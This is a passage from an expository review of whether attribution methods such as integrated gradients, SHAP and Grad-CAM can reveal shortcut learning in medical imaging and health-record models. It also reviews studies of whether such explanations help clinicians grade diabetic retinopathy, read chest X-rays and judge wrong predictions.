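In 2020, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks on the same kind of data in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Their first dataset had 408 X-rays of infected patients, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 X-rays of other patients from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the lettering on the images, therefore predicted the diagnosis. The second dataset came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, but the X-rays of infected and uninfected patients still came from different collections.

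They then tested each network on the other dataset. Janizek's dissertation gives the areas under the ROC curve:

| Training data | New X-rays from the same sources | X-rays from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| American hospital and published images | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Since 0.50 is chance, the first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing and the second about 60 percent.

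To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, with uninfected patients' X-rays from the training data as baselines. The scores sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on published images, the image edges and the diaphragm. Radiologists don't routinely use these other features to look for COVID-19.

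For the second method, which didn't depend on the classifiers' gradients, DeGrave and colleagues trained a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learn to turn images from one collection into convincing images from another and back. To make an uninfected patient's X-ray look infected, the CycleGAN clouded the lungs, as the real disease can. It also changed the letters and the brightness of the image borders. These changes show how the collections differ, which isn't necessarily what a classifier uses. But the classifiers reliably gave the altered images the opposite diagnosis, so the changes must have included most of what the classifiers relied on.

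The CycleGAN changed the lungs and the letters together, so the team tested the letters alone by swapping these side markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. For the uninfected patient, the logit rose from -13.86 to -0.01, raising the predicted probability from about one in a million to almost 50 percent. Swapping random patches of the same size had a larger effect in only 4 of 1,000 trials. For the infected patient, the logit fell from 10.00 to 4.37, but the probability was still almost 99 percent. The markers affected the predictions, but the network also relied on other features to diagnose the infected patient. The team later repeated the swaps on a random sample of X-rays and got similar results.

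This is good evidence that a relative of integrated gradients can locate a shortcut, but weaker evidence that the method can find one nobody suspects. According to the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the team worked, the way other researchers had assembled the training data had already led the team to suspect that the networks had learned to recognize datasets. The drop in accuracy then supported that suspicion before anyone had to interpret a map.

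Other teams had looked at attribution maps without suspecting a shortcut. Janizek lists several that had badly confounded data and checked their networks with these maps, mostly from a different method called Grad-CAM. Each team published one to three X-rays and reported no sign of a shortcut. Janizek recommends examining a sample of the whole population, though he found this very laborious.

### Planting a hospital tag

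Researchers can test an audit by planting a shortcut, because they then know what the audit should find. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of dogs. For example, they trained a network to sort the hand X-rays by stage of bone development, and added the tag "MGH" to every training image of a child before puberty. For other networks, the shortcut was a striped pattern or a blurred background.

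They tested whether each network used the shortcut by adding it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as dependent on the shortcut if more than 85 percent of these images switched to the linked class, and as normal if less than 10 percent did.

For integrated gradients they used a black baseline. They compared maps with the structural similarity index, on which they read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. An ideal map for a dependent network would highlight only the shortcut. These are the results for integrated gradients:

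| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: dependent network's map and the ideal map | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Tag: normal network's map and the same ideal map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Blur: dependent network's map and the ideal map | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

The first row shows that the maps highlight the tag, but the second row is nearly as high for knees and dogs, where the network hardly reacts to the tag. An auditor who saw a highlighted tag on a knee X-ray could not tell from the map whether the network relied on it. The black baseline may contribute to the highlighting, because a white tag is far from black and integrated gradients multiplies by that distance. But plain gradients, which don't use a baseline, also highlighted the tag in normal networks, so the baseline can't be the whole explanation. The index may also inflate both rows, since two mostly dark maps resemble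 each other wherever they are dark.

Blur was much harder to find. Even an auditor who suspected it would have learned little from maps with a similarity of 0.17 to 0.31.

Adebayo and colleagues also simulated an auditor who doesn't know about the tag and sees only images without it. For these images, they compared the maps of the network that relied on the tag with those of a normal network. The similarity was between 0.35 and 0.39, and they concluded that an auditor wouldn't notice the problem from the maps. That's debatable, because the maps were only weakly similar by the researchers' own scale. The comparison also lacks a control because it doesn't include the similarity between two normal networks' maps. In practice, though, an auditor has only one network, so there are no other maps to compare.

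In one experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. When the classifier depended on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image. The median with maps was 3 whether or not participants knew about possible shortcuts. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The experiment didn't include integrated gradients.

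*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS) (2022)* takes the more hopeful view that some explanations may help detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to measure how well any type of explanation does this. Even so, an explanation can contain information about a shortcut and still be useless to an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

### Forcing the network to use the shortcut

A network may ignore a planted shortcut if the image offers an easier clue, and then a map that leaves out the shortcut is correct. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, prevented this by making the original image useless for predicting the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species, relabelled them by coin flip, and then altered every photograph labelled positive, for example by adding a watermark or shifting the color. A network that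 ignores the alteration can't be right more than half the time on average. If it is right 95 percent of the time, almost all of its accuracy must come from the alteration.

About 70 of the 100 networks passed 95 percent. For these, the altered region should have received nearly 100 percent of the total absolute attribution. The best of the five methods was SHAP, which Zhou and colleagues ran using GradientExplainer, a version that computes expected gradients according to SHAP's documentation. On average it gave the region 69 percent. A random map would have given it about 40 percent, because the region covered 40 percent of the image, so SHAP got about halfway from chance to the right answer. Zhou and colleagues didn't test integrated gradients with a single baseline.

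Expected gradients detected a watermark more easily when the lettering was larger, which is unfortunate because people need the most help with alterations they can't see. All the methods also tended to detect a watermark better when it was present than when the network based its decision on the watermark's absence.

Absence is an even bigger problem in health records. Suppose a model uses a billing code that only one hospital enters, coded as 1 for present and 0 for absent, and the baseline is all zeros. A patient without the code then gets a score of zero for it, even if its absence is the main reason for her low predicted risk. In a model that reads a sequence of codes, the missing code has no place in the list to receive a score. Using an average over real patients as the baseline would give the absence some credit in the first model, but not in the second.

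Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their chosen method before any real audit by training a model that has to use a known feature and checking that the method finds it. A hospital could do this with its own records by shuffling the outcomes, adding a harmless administrative code to the patients whose shuffled outcome is positive, and retraining. If integrated gradients doesn't rank that code first for those patients, there is little reason to trust it to find shortcuts that nobody planted.

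### What the tests on medical data show

Few researchers seem to have done this for health records, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to time series. The most relevant recent comparison, *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models (2026)*, tested six attribution methods on records from MIMIC-IV, for predicting death, length of stay and a complication of diabetes. Integrated gradients with 50 steps was the second most faithful method, after one designed for transformers. But the study measured how predictions change when the highest-scoring entries are removed or kept, and a method can do well on that test without helping anyone recognize that an entry is a shortcut.

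In the closest test with a planted shortcut, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety (2025)* added a fixed pattern of noise to some electrocardiograms and looked for it by grouping the attribution maps of many patients. The same approach, applied to medical images, revealed a separate cluster of images with pacemakers. Grouping addresses a weakness of looking at maps one at a time, because a shortcut that affects 3 percent of patients can form its own cluster even though it would disappear in an average. Someone still has to look at the cluster and decide whether a pacemaker is a legitimate clue.

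An audit using SHAP rather than integrated gradients also found a real shortcut in hospital records. *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework* reports that one text field in a model for children's respiratory diseases had an unusually high score. The field contained phrases such as "wheeze present", which practically stated the diagnosis, so the developers removed it. This leak was easy to find because all the information was in one field with a conspicuous score. The paper warns that SHAP results can't rule out proxies or other leaks.

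### When several features carry the same information

An audit becomes harder when a shortcut is spread over many features. In the earlier example of one laboratory value stored in two columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, every model of the form

$$F(x) = a\,x_1 + (1-a)\,x_2$$

makes the same predictions for real patients, but against a baseline of zeros, a patient with 1 in both columns gets scores of $a$ and $1-a$. If training penalizes the squares of the weights, it will choose $a = 0.5$. If it penalizes their absolute values, every $a$ between 0 and 1 is equally good, and the starting point or the order of the data may decide. Without a penalty, training could even end at $a = 3$, which gives scores of 3 and -2 and makes one of two identical values look protective.

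A score of zero for $x_2$ therefore shows only that the model doesn't use that column directly. The model may still get all of the column's information from $x_1$. *Captum's GradientShap*, the documentation for a noisy version of expected gradients, acknowledges part of the problem when it states that the method assumes independent features.

An auditor can also miss a shortcut in a ranking when many features share it. Suppose a patient's hospital adds 0.6 to her logit, but the model infers the hospital from twelve features, such as local test names and billing codes, that each add 0.05. Creatinine adds 0.3 and lactate 0.2, so they top the ranking, although the hospital matters more than both together. Adding up the twelve scores would show this, and completeness makes the sum meaningful. But the auditor must know which features to add up. To find them, the auditor can measure how well each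 feature predicts the hospital and select those that predict it best.

Another remedy, which Janizek tried on gene-expression data with thousands of correlated features, is to average over many separately trained models. In 240 artificial datasets with known answers, correlation and nonlinearity made it harder for attribution methods to find the right genes, and averaging improved the results. The average shows what models trained on these data tend to use, which suits a scientist who wants to know which genes matter. An auditor has to be more careful, because the hospital's own model may use something else.

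### Proxies for race, insurance and hospital

A feature left out of a model's input, such as race, gets no attribution, but the model can still use it indirectly through features correlated with it, which get the attribution instead. Insurance can work the same way. If uninsured patients see doctors less often, their records contain fewer diagnoses, and a model may treat a short record as a sign of good health. An auditor would then see a low predicted risk and scores for a few ordinary diagnoses, with nothing to suggest that the patient's insurance had affected the prediction.

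Auditors can check whether the input reveals the attribute by training a second model to predict it. When DeGrave and colleagues retrained their COVID-19 network to predict the patient's sex, it succeeded almost perfectly, even on X-rays from the other dataset. This shows that the X-rays reveal sex, but the original model may not have used that information. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which clinical models often encoded age or sex, but this did not always make their predictions unfair.

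Achara and colleagues try to determine whether a model uses the information about sex available to it by comparing attributions from three models. The first is the model under audit. The second does the same task but was trained on data in which the disease is equally common in men and women. The third predicts sex. For each model, they divide each image into regions, rank the regions by average attribution, and take each region's median rank over all images. If the audited model's ranking correlates more strongly with the sex model's than the balanced model's ranking does, the audited model may be using sex as a shortcut. On chest X-rays and brain scans, these correlations changed with how strongly sex and disease were linked in the training data.

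The approach improves on inspecting maps because it can detect cues that no human can see. But two models may rely on the same region for different reasons, and Achara and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups (2026)* gives another argument against combining maps over a whole dataset, since a model may use a shortcut in different places in different images. The main limitation is that the auditor has to name an attribute, such as sex or hospital, before training a model for it, so the approach can't look for a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

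Ruling out a suspected shortcut is sometimes easier than finding an unsuspected one. *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms* describes a model that detects heart attacks, whose developers worried that it might recognize the recording machine. They tested this without attributions, by training a separate model on only the machine's location, software version and cart number. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.495, no better than chance, so recognizing the machine would not have helped in these data.

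### From a suspicion to a finding

A high score on a suspicious feature is a reason to experiment. The quickest experiment is to change the feature and rerun the model, using random changes of the same size as a control, as in the marker swaps. In a health record, one could replace a local test name with another hospital's name for the same test. If the predicted risk changes, the model uses the name, whatever its attribution was. If many features in the record identify the hospital, one has to change them together, because the model may still infer the hospital from those left unchanged.

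Removing the feature and retraining tests whether a model needs it, not whether the old model used it. Janizek reports that the COVID-19 team cropped the X-rays to the central 75 percent to remove the lettering and trained new networks, which did no better on the other dataset. The swaps had already shown that the letters mattered to the original networks. Janizek attributes the result to the new networks switching to other shortcuts, such as the position of the shoulder blades or the size of the heart's outline. If accuracy stays the same after retraining, the old model may therefore have ignored the feature or used it heavily.

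Testing on data in which the correlation is broken avoids this ambiguity, because it doesn't require a complete list of clues. The model from the start of this section, which recognizes only the hospital, would give these results:

| Disease rate at A and B in the test data | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|
| 5 and 50 percent, as in training | 0.78 |
| 25 and 25 percent | 0.50 |
| 50 and 5 percent | 0.22 |

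A model that relied only on signs of disease that look the same at both hospitals would have the same area in every row. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* ran this kind of test on a classifier for narrowed leg arteries. Photoacoustic imaging makes pictures from the sound that tissue emits when a laser heats it, and each device leaves its own traces in the picture. The classifier's training data had a correlation of -0.5 between device and disease. With equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, that means one device examined 75 percent of the sick patients and 25 percent of the healthy ones. The classifier did well when the test data had the same correlation or a stronger one. Otherwise, its accuracy fell sharply as the correlation moved further from the one in training. A classifier trained on data without the correlation had stable accuracy throughout.

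A test at another hospital can expose a shortcut only if the correlation behind it is different there. In both COVID-19 datasets, men made up a larger share of the infected patients than of the uninfected, so a network that had learned to recognize men would keep some of its accuracy at the new site. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that even external testing can miss a shortcut. An auditor who suspects that a network relies on sex has to balance the test data by sex or measure accuracy separately for men and women.

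The most convincing confirmation comes from training on better data. For a third dataset, the team drew infected and uninfected patients from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. Although this dataset had about a twentieth as many images as the earlier Spanish one, the area under the curve on the American data and published images rose from 0.70 to 0.80. The attributions shifted towards the lungs, but some still fell on areas where a shortcut might remain.

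## Do the explanations help clinicians?

The first medical use of integrated gradients was for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors grade the disease by looking for small lesions, such as hemorrhages, in a photograph of the back of the eye. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts the grade, using a black image as the baseline. They hoped specialists would use the explanations to decide borderline cases and to judge how far to trust the network. In the example they published, the scores highlighted a few small spots that matched visible lesions. Scores were positive on the borders of the lesions and negative inside, which they took to mean that the network focuses on the border.

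A doctor could misread a negative interior as evidence against the disease. Many of these lesions are darker than the retina around them, so suppose a simple detector outputs the brightness of the border minus the brightness of the interior:

| Spot | Border | Interior | Output | Scores against a black baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark lesion | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.6, -0.2 |
| Healthy retina | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6, -0.6 |

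The interior gets a negative score because it is brighter than black, even though the detector responds to its darkness. The healthy spot also has larger scores than the lesion, and they cancel only when added up. The real network is far more complicated, but its map had the same pattern of signs.

### Most of the benefit came from the prediction

Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019), in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, tested whether such maps help doctors. Ten ophthalmologists (five generalists, four retina specialists and one retina fellow) graded 1,796 images from 1,612 patients with diabetes on a five-level scale. They worked unaided, with a chart of the network's predicted grades, or with the chart and a heatmap. The reference grades came from a separate adjudication. These are the average results for detecting moderate or worse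 disease, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Condition | True-positive rate | True-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 79.4% (72.3–86.5) | 96.6% (95.9–97.4) |
| Predicted grades | 87.5% (85.1–89.9) | 96.1% (95.5–96.7) |
| Predicted grades and heatmap | 88.7% (84.9–92.5) | 95.5% (94.8–96.1) |

The true-positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points. The predicted grades alone accounted for 8.1 of them, and the heatmap added the other 1.2, which is well within the margin of error. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have moderate or worse disease, clinicians shown the predicted grades would find about eight more cases and raise four or five more false alarms. Adding the heatmap would lead them to find about one further case and raise about five further false alarms, if these small differences are real.

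The heatmaps also did some harm. When doctors had both the grades and the heatmap, their accuracy on the five-level scale improved for patients with retinopathy but fell for patients without it (P = 0.006). This may be because a heatmap can highlight areas even in a healthy eye, as with the healthy spot above, and a doctor looking for lesions may mistake a highlighted area for one.

Both kinds of help made the doctors more confident but slower. They sped up with practice, especially when they had heatmaps, so unfamiliarity may have caused part of the delay. Retina specialists with help from the network were more accurate than either the unaided readers or the network alone, which suggests they did more than copy its answers.

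*Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018), Google's announcement of the study, describes a patient whose sight was at risk. Two of three unaided doctors missed the disease, but all three who saw the network's predictions caught it. This is a good argument for showing doctors the prediction, but it is not evidence that the heatmap helped.

Heatmaps may help in some cases. An earlier abstract of the study, *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), reports additional benefits when the patient had retinopathy but the network was uncertain, when the image quality was poor, and when the disease was advanced but had signs that doctors often missed, such as scars from laser treatment. One would expect highlighting parts of the image to help in these cases, but a hospital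 can't select all of them in advance because it doesn't yet know who has the disease.

*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a screening system whose developers responded to these results by showing explanations only when the system predicts retinopathy. For those images, it computes integrated gradients with 20 steps, groups the highlighted pixels into clusters and draws a circle around each cluster. Doctors therefore see no circles on healthy eyes that the network classifies correctly, but they still see circles on a healthy eye if the network wrongly predicts retinopathy.

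### Boxes that made doctors faster

Another retinopathy study got better results from a different kind of explanation. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a network that scores small, overlapping patches of the retina and averages the scores to make its prediction, so it does not need a separate attribution method. Six ophthalmologists decided whether each of 60 images showed any retinopathy, first unaided, then with the network's prediction and confidence, and finally with those plus up to 12 boxes around the highest-scoring patches.

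| | Unaided | Prediction | Prediction and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all images | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Seconds per image | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |

The prediction again accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy, 14.7 of 17.5 percentage points. The boxes seem to help most with mild disease, but the difference from the prediction alone was not statistically significant (P = 0.13). They clearly saved time, though practice may explain some of the saving if the doctors did the three tasks in that order. Three of the six doctors also co-wrote the paper, and such a small group may not represent ophthalmologists in general.

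Djoumessi and colleagues also drew boxes using integrated gradients and guided backpropagation on a standard network. These boxes contained lesions much less often than the patch network's boxes. On one dataset, 94.1 percent of the patch network's boxes contained lesions, compared with 65.6 percent of those from guided backpropagation. Both the network and the explanation method differed, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

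### What nurses and physicians prefer

Clinicians might value an explanation even if it hardly changes their accuracy. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two American academic medical centers. The participants saw five synthetic patients whom a recurrent network had placed at high risk of dying or moving to intensive care within 24 hours. For each patient, they ranked the five features that best indicated the high risk, then saw three explanations in random order and could change their ranking after each one:

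- Integrated gradients scored each feature at each time, with the median of 100 training cases as the baseline.
- A counterfactual showed changes that would bring the patient below the high-risk threshold, such as a lower heart rate and a higher blood pressure.
- A rule listed conditions that were enough to keep the prediction high, such as a lactate above 1.4 together with a fast heart rate.

Participants rated their agreement with statements about each explanation from -2 to +2. These are the averages over the five cases:

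| | Integrated gradients | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It helped me understand how the model predicts | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Number of features whose rank changed | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Integrated gradients scored highest on every measure, and its leads were statistically significant after adjustment for factors such as the participant's role and the order of the explanations. When participants rated each type of explanation again at the end, only the lead in influence remained significant. Of the 39 participants, 18 wanted to see several types together, and 30 preferred a short list of the most important features to a full one. Physicians considered explanations more important after using them, but nurses' opinions didn't change.

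These ratings show what clinicians like, but not whether they read the scores correctly. Brown and colleagues standardised each patient's scores before displaying them, which can change a score's sign. If three features have scores of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, subtracting the average of 0.02 makes the first two negative, even though they raised the predicted risk. A nurse could say she understood the display and still think those two features were protective, but nobody tested for this mistake.

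The changes in ranking are also hard to interpret because there was no correct ranking to compare them with. Brown and colleagues see them as a sign that explanations can improve decisions, but a clinician who moves a feature up because the model used it may have learned something about the patient or may just have deferred to the model.

### Agreement with experts

*Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR* (Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with each other and with what experts consider important. One set of models predicted deterioration alerts for adults within eight hours, and another predicted children's readmission within 30 days, both in Brisbane. The explanations came from SHAP, the coefficients of a regression model, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes a network's output back through its layers. The study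 did not test integrated gradients.

Agreement between the methods was generally poor to moderate. For deterioration, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition shared only two of their top five features, oxygen saturation and the number of recorded vital signs. SHAP ranked length of stay first, and deep Taylor decomposition ranked level of consciousness first. Both are reasonable to a clinician. However, the methods explained different kinds of models, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences in what the models use.

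For readmission, only one of the experts' suggested predictors ranked in the top five by regression coefficient, compared with at least three for each of the other methods. This surprised Brankovic and colleagues because clinicians trust regression most. But a regression model's coefficients are the model itself, so the mismatch can't come from an unfaithful explanation. The experts may have been wrong about these children, or the model may have found other features with the same information.

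The experts also accepted the number of recorded vital signs as a sensible predictor because it reflects how closely staff are watching the patient. It therefore raises the same doubt as the laboratory orders discussed earlier.

### Do heatmaps find disease on chest X-rays?

For images, researchers can compare a saliency map with the area a radiologist marks as diseased. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison for pneumonia and for pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung. The study tested eight methods and treated each pixel's score as a prediction of whether the pixel lay inside the marked area. The low benchmark was the average of all the marked areas in the training and validation images, which is the same map for every patient. The high benchmark was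 a separate network trained to find the disease.

| Area under the precision-recall curve | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Average of earlier marked areas | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI, the best of the eight methods | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to find the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Integrated gradients did worse than the average map on both diseases. For pneumonia, its maps from a trained network located the disease no better than its maps from a random one (P = 0.83). It also failed the study's randomisation test and gave dissimilar maps for separately trained networks, so it failed every criterion on both datasets.

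Some of this may be due to how Arun and colleagues used the method and scored the maps. They used 25 steps, while some of the image networks described earlier needed well over 100 for accurate scores. Their measure also rewards maps that fill the whole marked area, so a map that highlights only a lesion's border, like the one from 2017, scores poorly even if it would direct a doctor to the right place. XRAI groups integrated gradients scores into regions, which probably helped it come first.

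When a map is used to point to disease, a fairer test is whether its highest point falls inside the diseased area. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) applied this test to 520 findings that radiologists had also located. Maps from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions, hit the area 57.5 percent of the time for a convolutional network and 38.1 percent for a transformer. Radiologists hit it 88.8 percent of the time. A 2022 study led by Saporta, Rajpurkar and Lungren compared seven methods on ten conditions, and Harvard Medical School reported it under the title *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*.

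### When the map misses the lesion

A map that misses the disease may still correctly show what the network relies on, just as a map may highlight the water around a boat because the network uses the water to recognize the boat. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube into the chest, and Arun and colleagues point out that much of the tube may lie outside the marked area. If the network relies on the tube, a faithful map should highlight it and would therefore score poorly.

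To separate the two faults, one has to know what the network used. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, checked this for six models that answer questions about X-rays. They kept an X-ray only if it passed three tests:

1. The model correctly answered whether the image showed a certain finding.
2. The answer changed when an image editor removed the finding from the area that experts had marked.
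3. The answer stayed the same when the editor altered the rest of the image.

In these cases the model's answer depends on the marked area, so a map that misses it is harder to excuse. None of the 11 existing methods located the area reliably. One of them highlighted practically the whole image, which shows how much of a map would fall inside the area without any knowledge of where it is:

| Dataset | Share of highlighted region inside the marked area, integrated gradients | The same share when highlighting everything | Share of the marked area that integrated gradients covered |
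|---|---|---|---|
| ImaGenome | 46.4% | 39.3% | 13.5% |
| VinDr-CXR | 15.1% | 7.7% | 30.4% |
| PadChest-GR | 33.9% | 22.7% | 20.7% |

Integrated gradients did better than chance, but most of what it highlighted lay outside the marked area. Xiong and colleagues' own method, which blacks out one part of the anatomy at a time and measures the effect on the model's answer, overlapped the marked area better on all three datasets. The comparison somewhat favors their method, because the benchmark also selects cases by changing part of the image. The benchmark also compares each X-ray with the same X-ray without the finding, while integrated gradients compares it with a baseline image. Still, a doctor who asks why the model reported a finding probably has the benchmark's comparison in mind.

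### Plausible explanations of wrong predictions

The greatest worry is that a convincing explanation will lead doctors to accept a wrong prediction. Average accuracy can hide this. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients, and a doctor accepts 90 percent of its correct predictions and half of its wrong ones. She is right about 82 patients. Explanations then make her more trusting, so she accepts 95 percent of the correct predictions and 70 percent of the wrong ones:

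| | Correct predictions she accepts | Wrong predictions she overrules | Patients she is right about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| With explanations | 76 | 6 | 82 |

The clinician's accuracy is the same, but she now accepts 14 wrong predictions instead of 10. A study therefore has to report results for wrong predictions separately.

Djoumessi and colleagues found that when their network was wrong, neither its prediction nor the boxes had a significant effect on the doctors' accuracy. This is reassuring but weak evidence. Six doctors judged only 15 such images in each condition, and with 90 decisions per condition, the margin of error for a difference between two conditions is roughly 15 percentage points either way. On these images, the doctors also decided faster with the boxes than with the prediction alone, which could mean that they checked less.

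Two clinicians examined 30 images that the network had confidently but wrongly classified as diseased. The boxes on these images typically contained real abnormalities related to retinopathy, but too few or too mild for a diagnosis. A doctor who checked only whether each box contained something suspicious would often have agreed with the network.

Brown and colleagues found that explanations raised clinicians' trust, but all five of their patients were meant to be at high risk, so the results can't show whether explanations would also raise trust in a wrong prediction. They cite earlier work in which explanations of wrong predictions led to worse decisions. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study in which explanations failed to offset the harm that a systematically biased model did to clinicians' decisions. That result counts against relying on explanations as a safeguard, though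 it doesn't mean they added to the harm.

Doctors could use the maps to catch wrong predictions if those predictions' maps looked different from the maps of correct ones. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on X-rays from the hospital where they had trained their two networks and from hospitals in California and Hanoi. For each map, they divided the share of the attribution that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest covered. If 75 percent of the attribution falls on a chest that fills half of the image, the result is 1.5. Between 47 and 66 percent of the networks' positive findings were wrong, so there were many errors to detect.

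They measured how well this ratio separated correct findings from wrong ones, using the area under the ROC curve. For the convolutional network, the area was close to chance at the training hospital (0.484) and in California (0.487), but it was 0.618 in Hanoi. The network's confidence, measured by how far its output was above the threshold for a positive finding, gave an area of 0.646 at the training hospital and 0.685 in Hanoi. Adding the ratio to a confidence-based detector increased the area by no more than 0.011 for either network at any hospital, even at the upper end of the confidence intervals.

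For these networks, a map that stayed on the chest was little reason to trust the finding. In Hanoi, 56.6 percent of the convolutional network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping the half with the most chest-centered maps lowered this to 50.3 percent, and keeping the half with the highest confidence lowered it to 42.1 percent. The study used Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP but not integrated gradients, which might do better. The ratio is also crude because it misses maps that highlight the wrong part of the lung, which a radiologist would notice.
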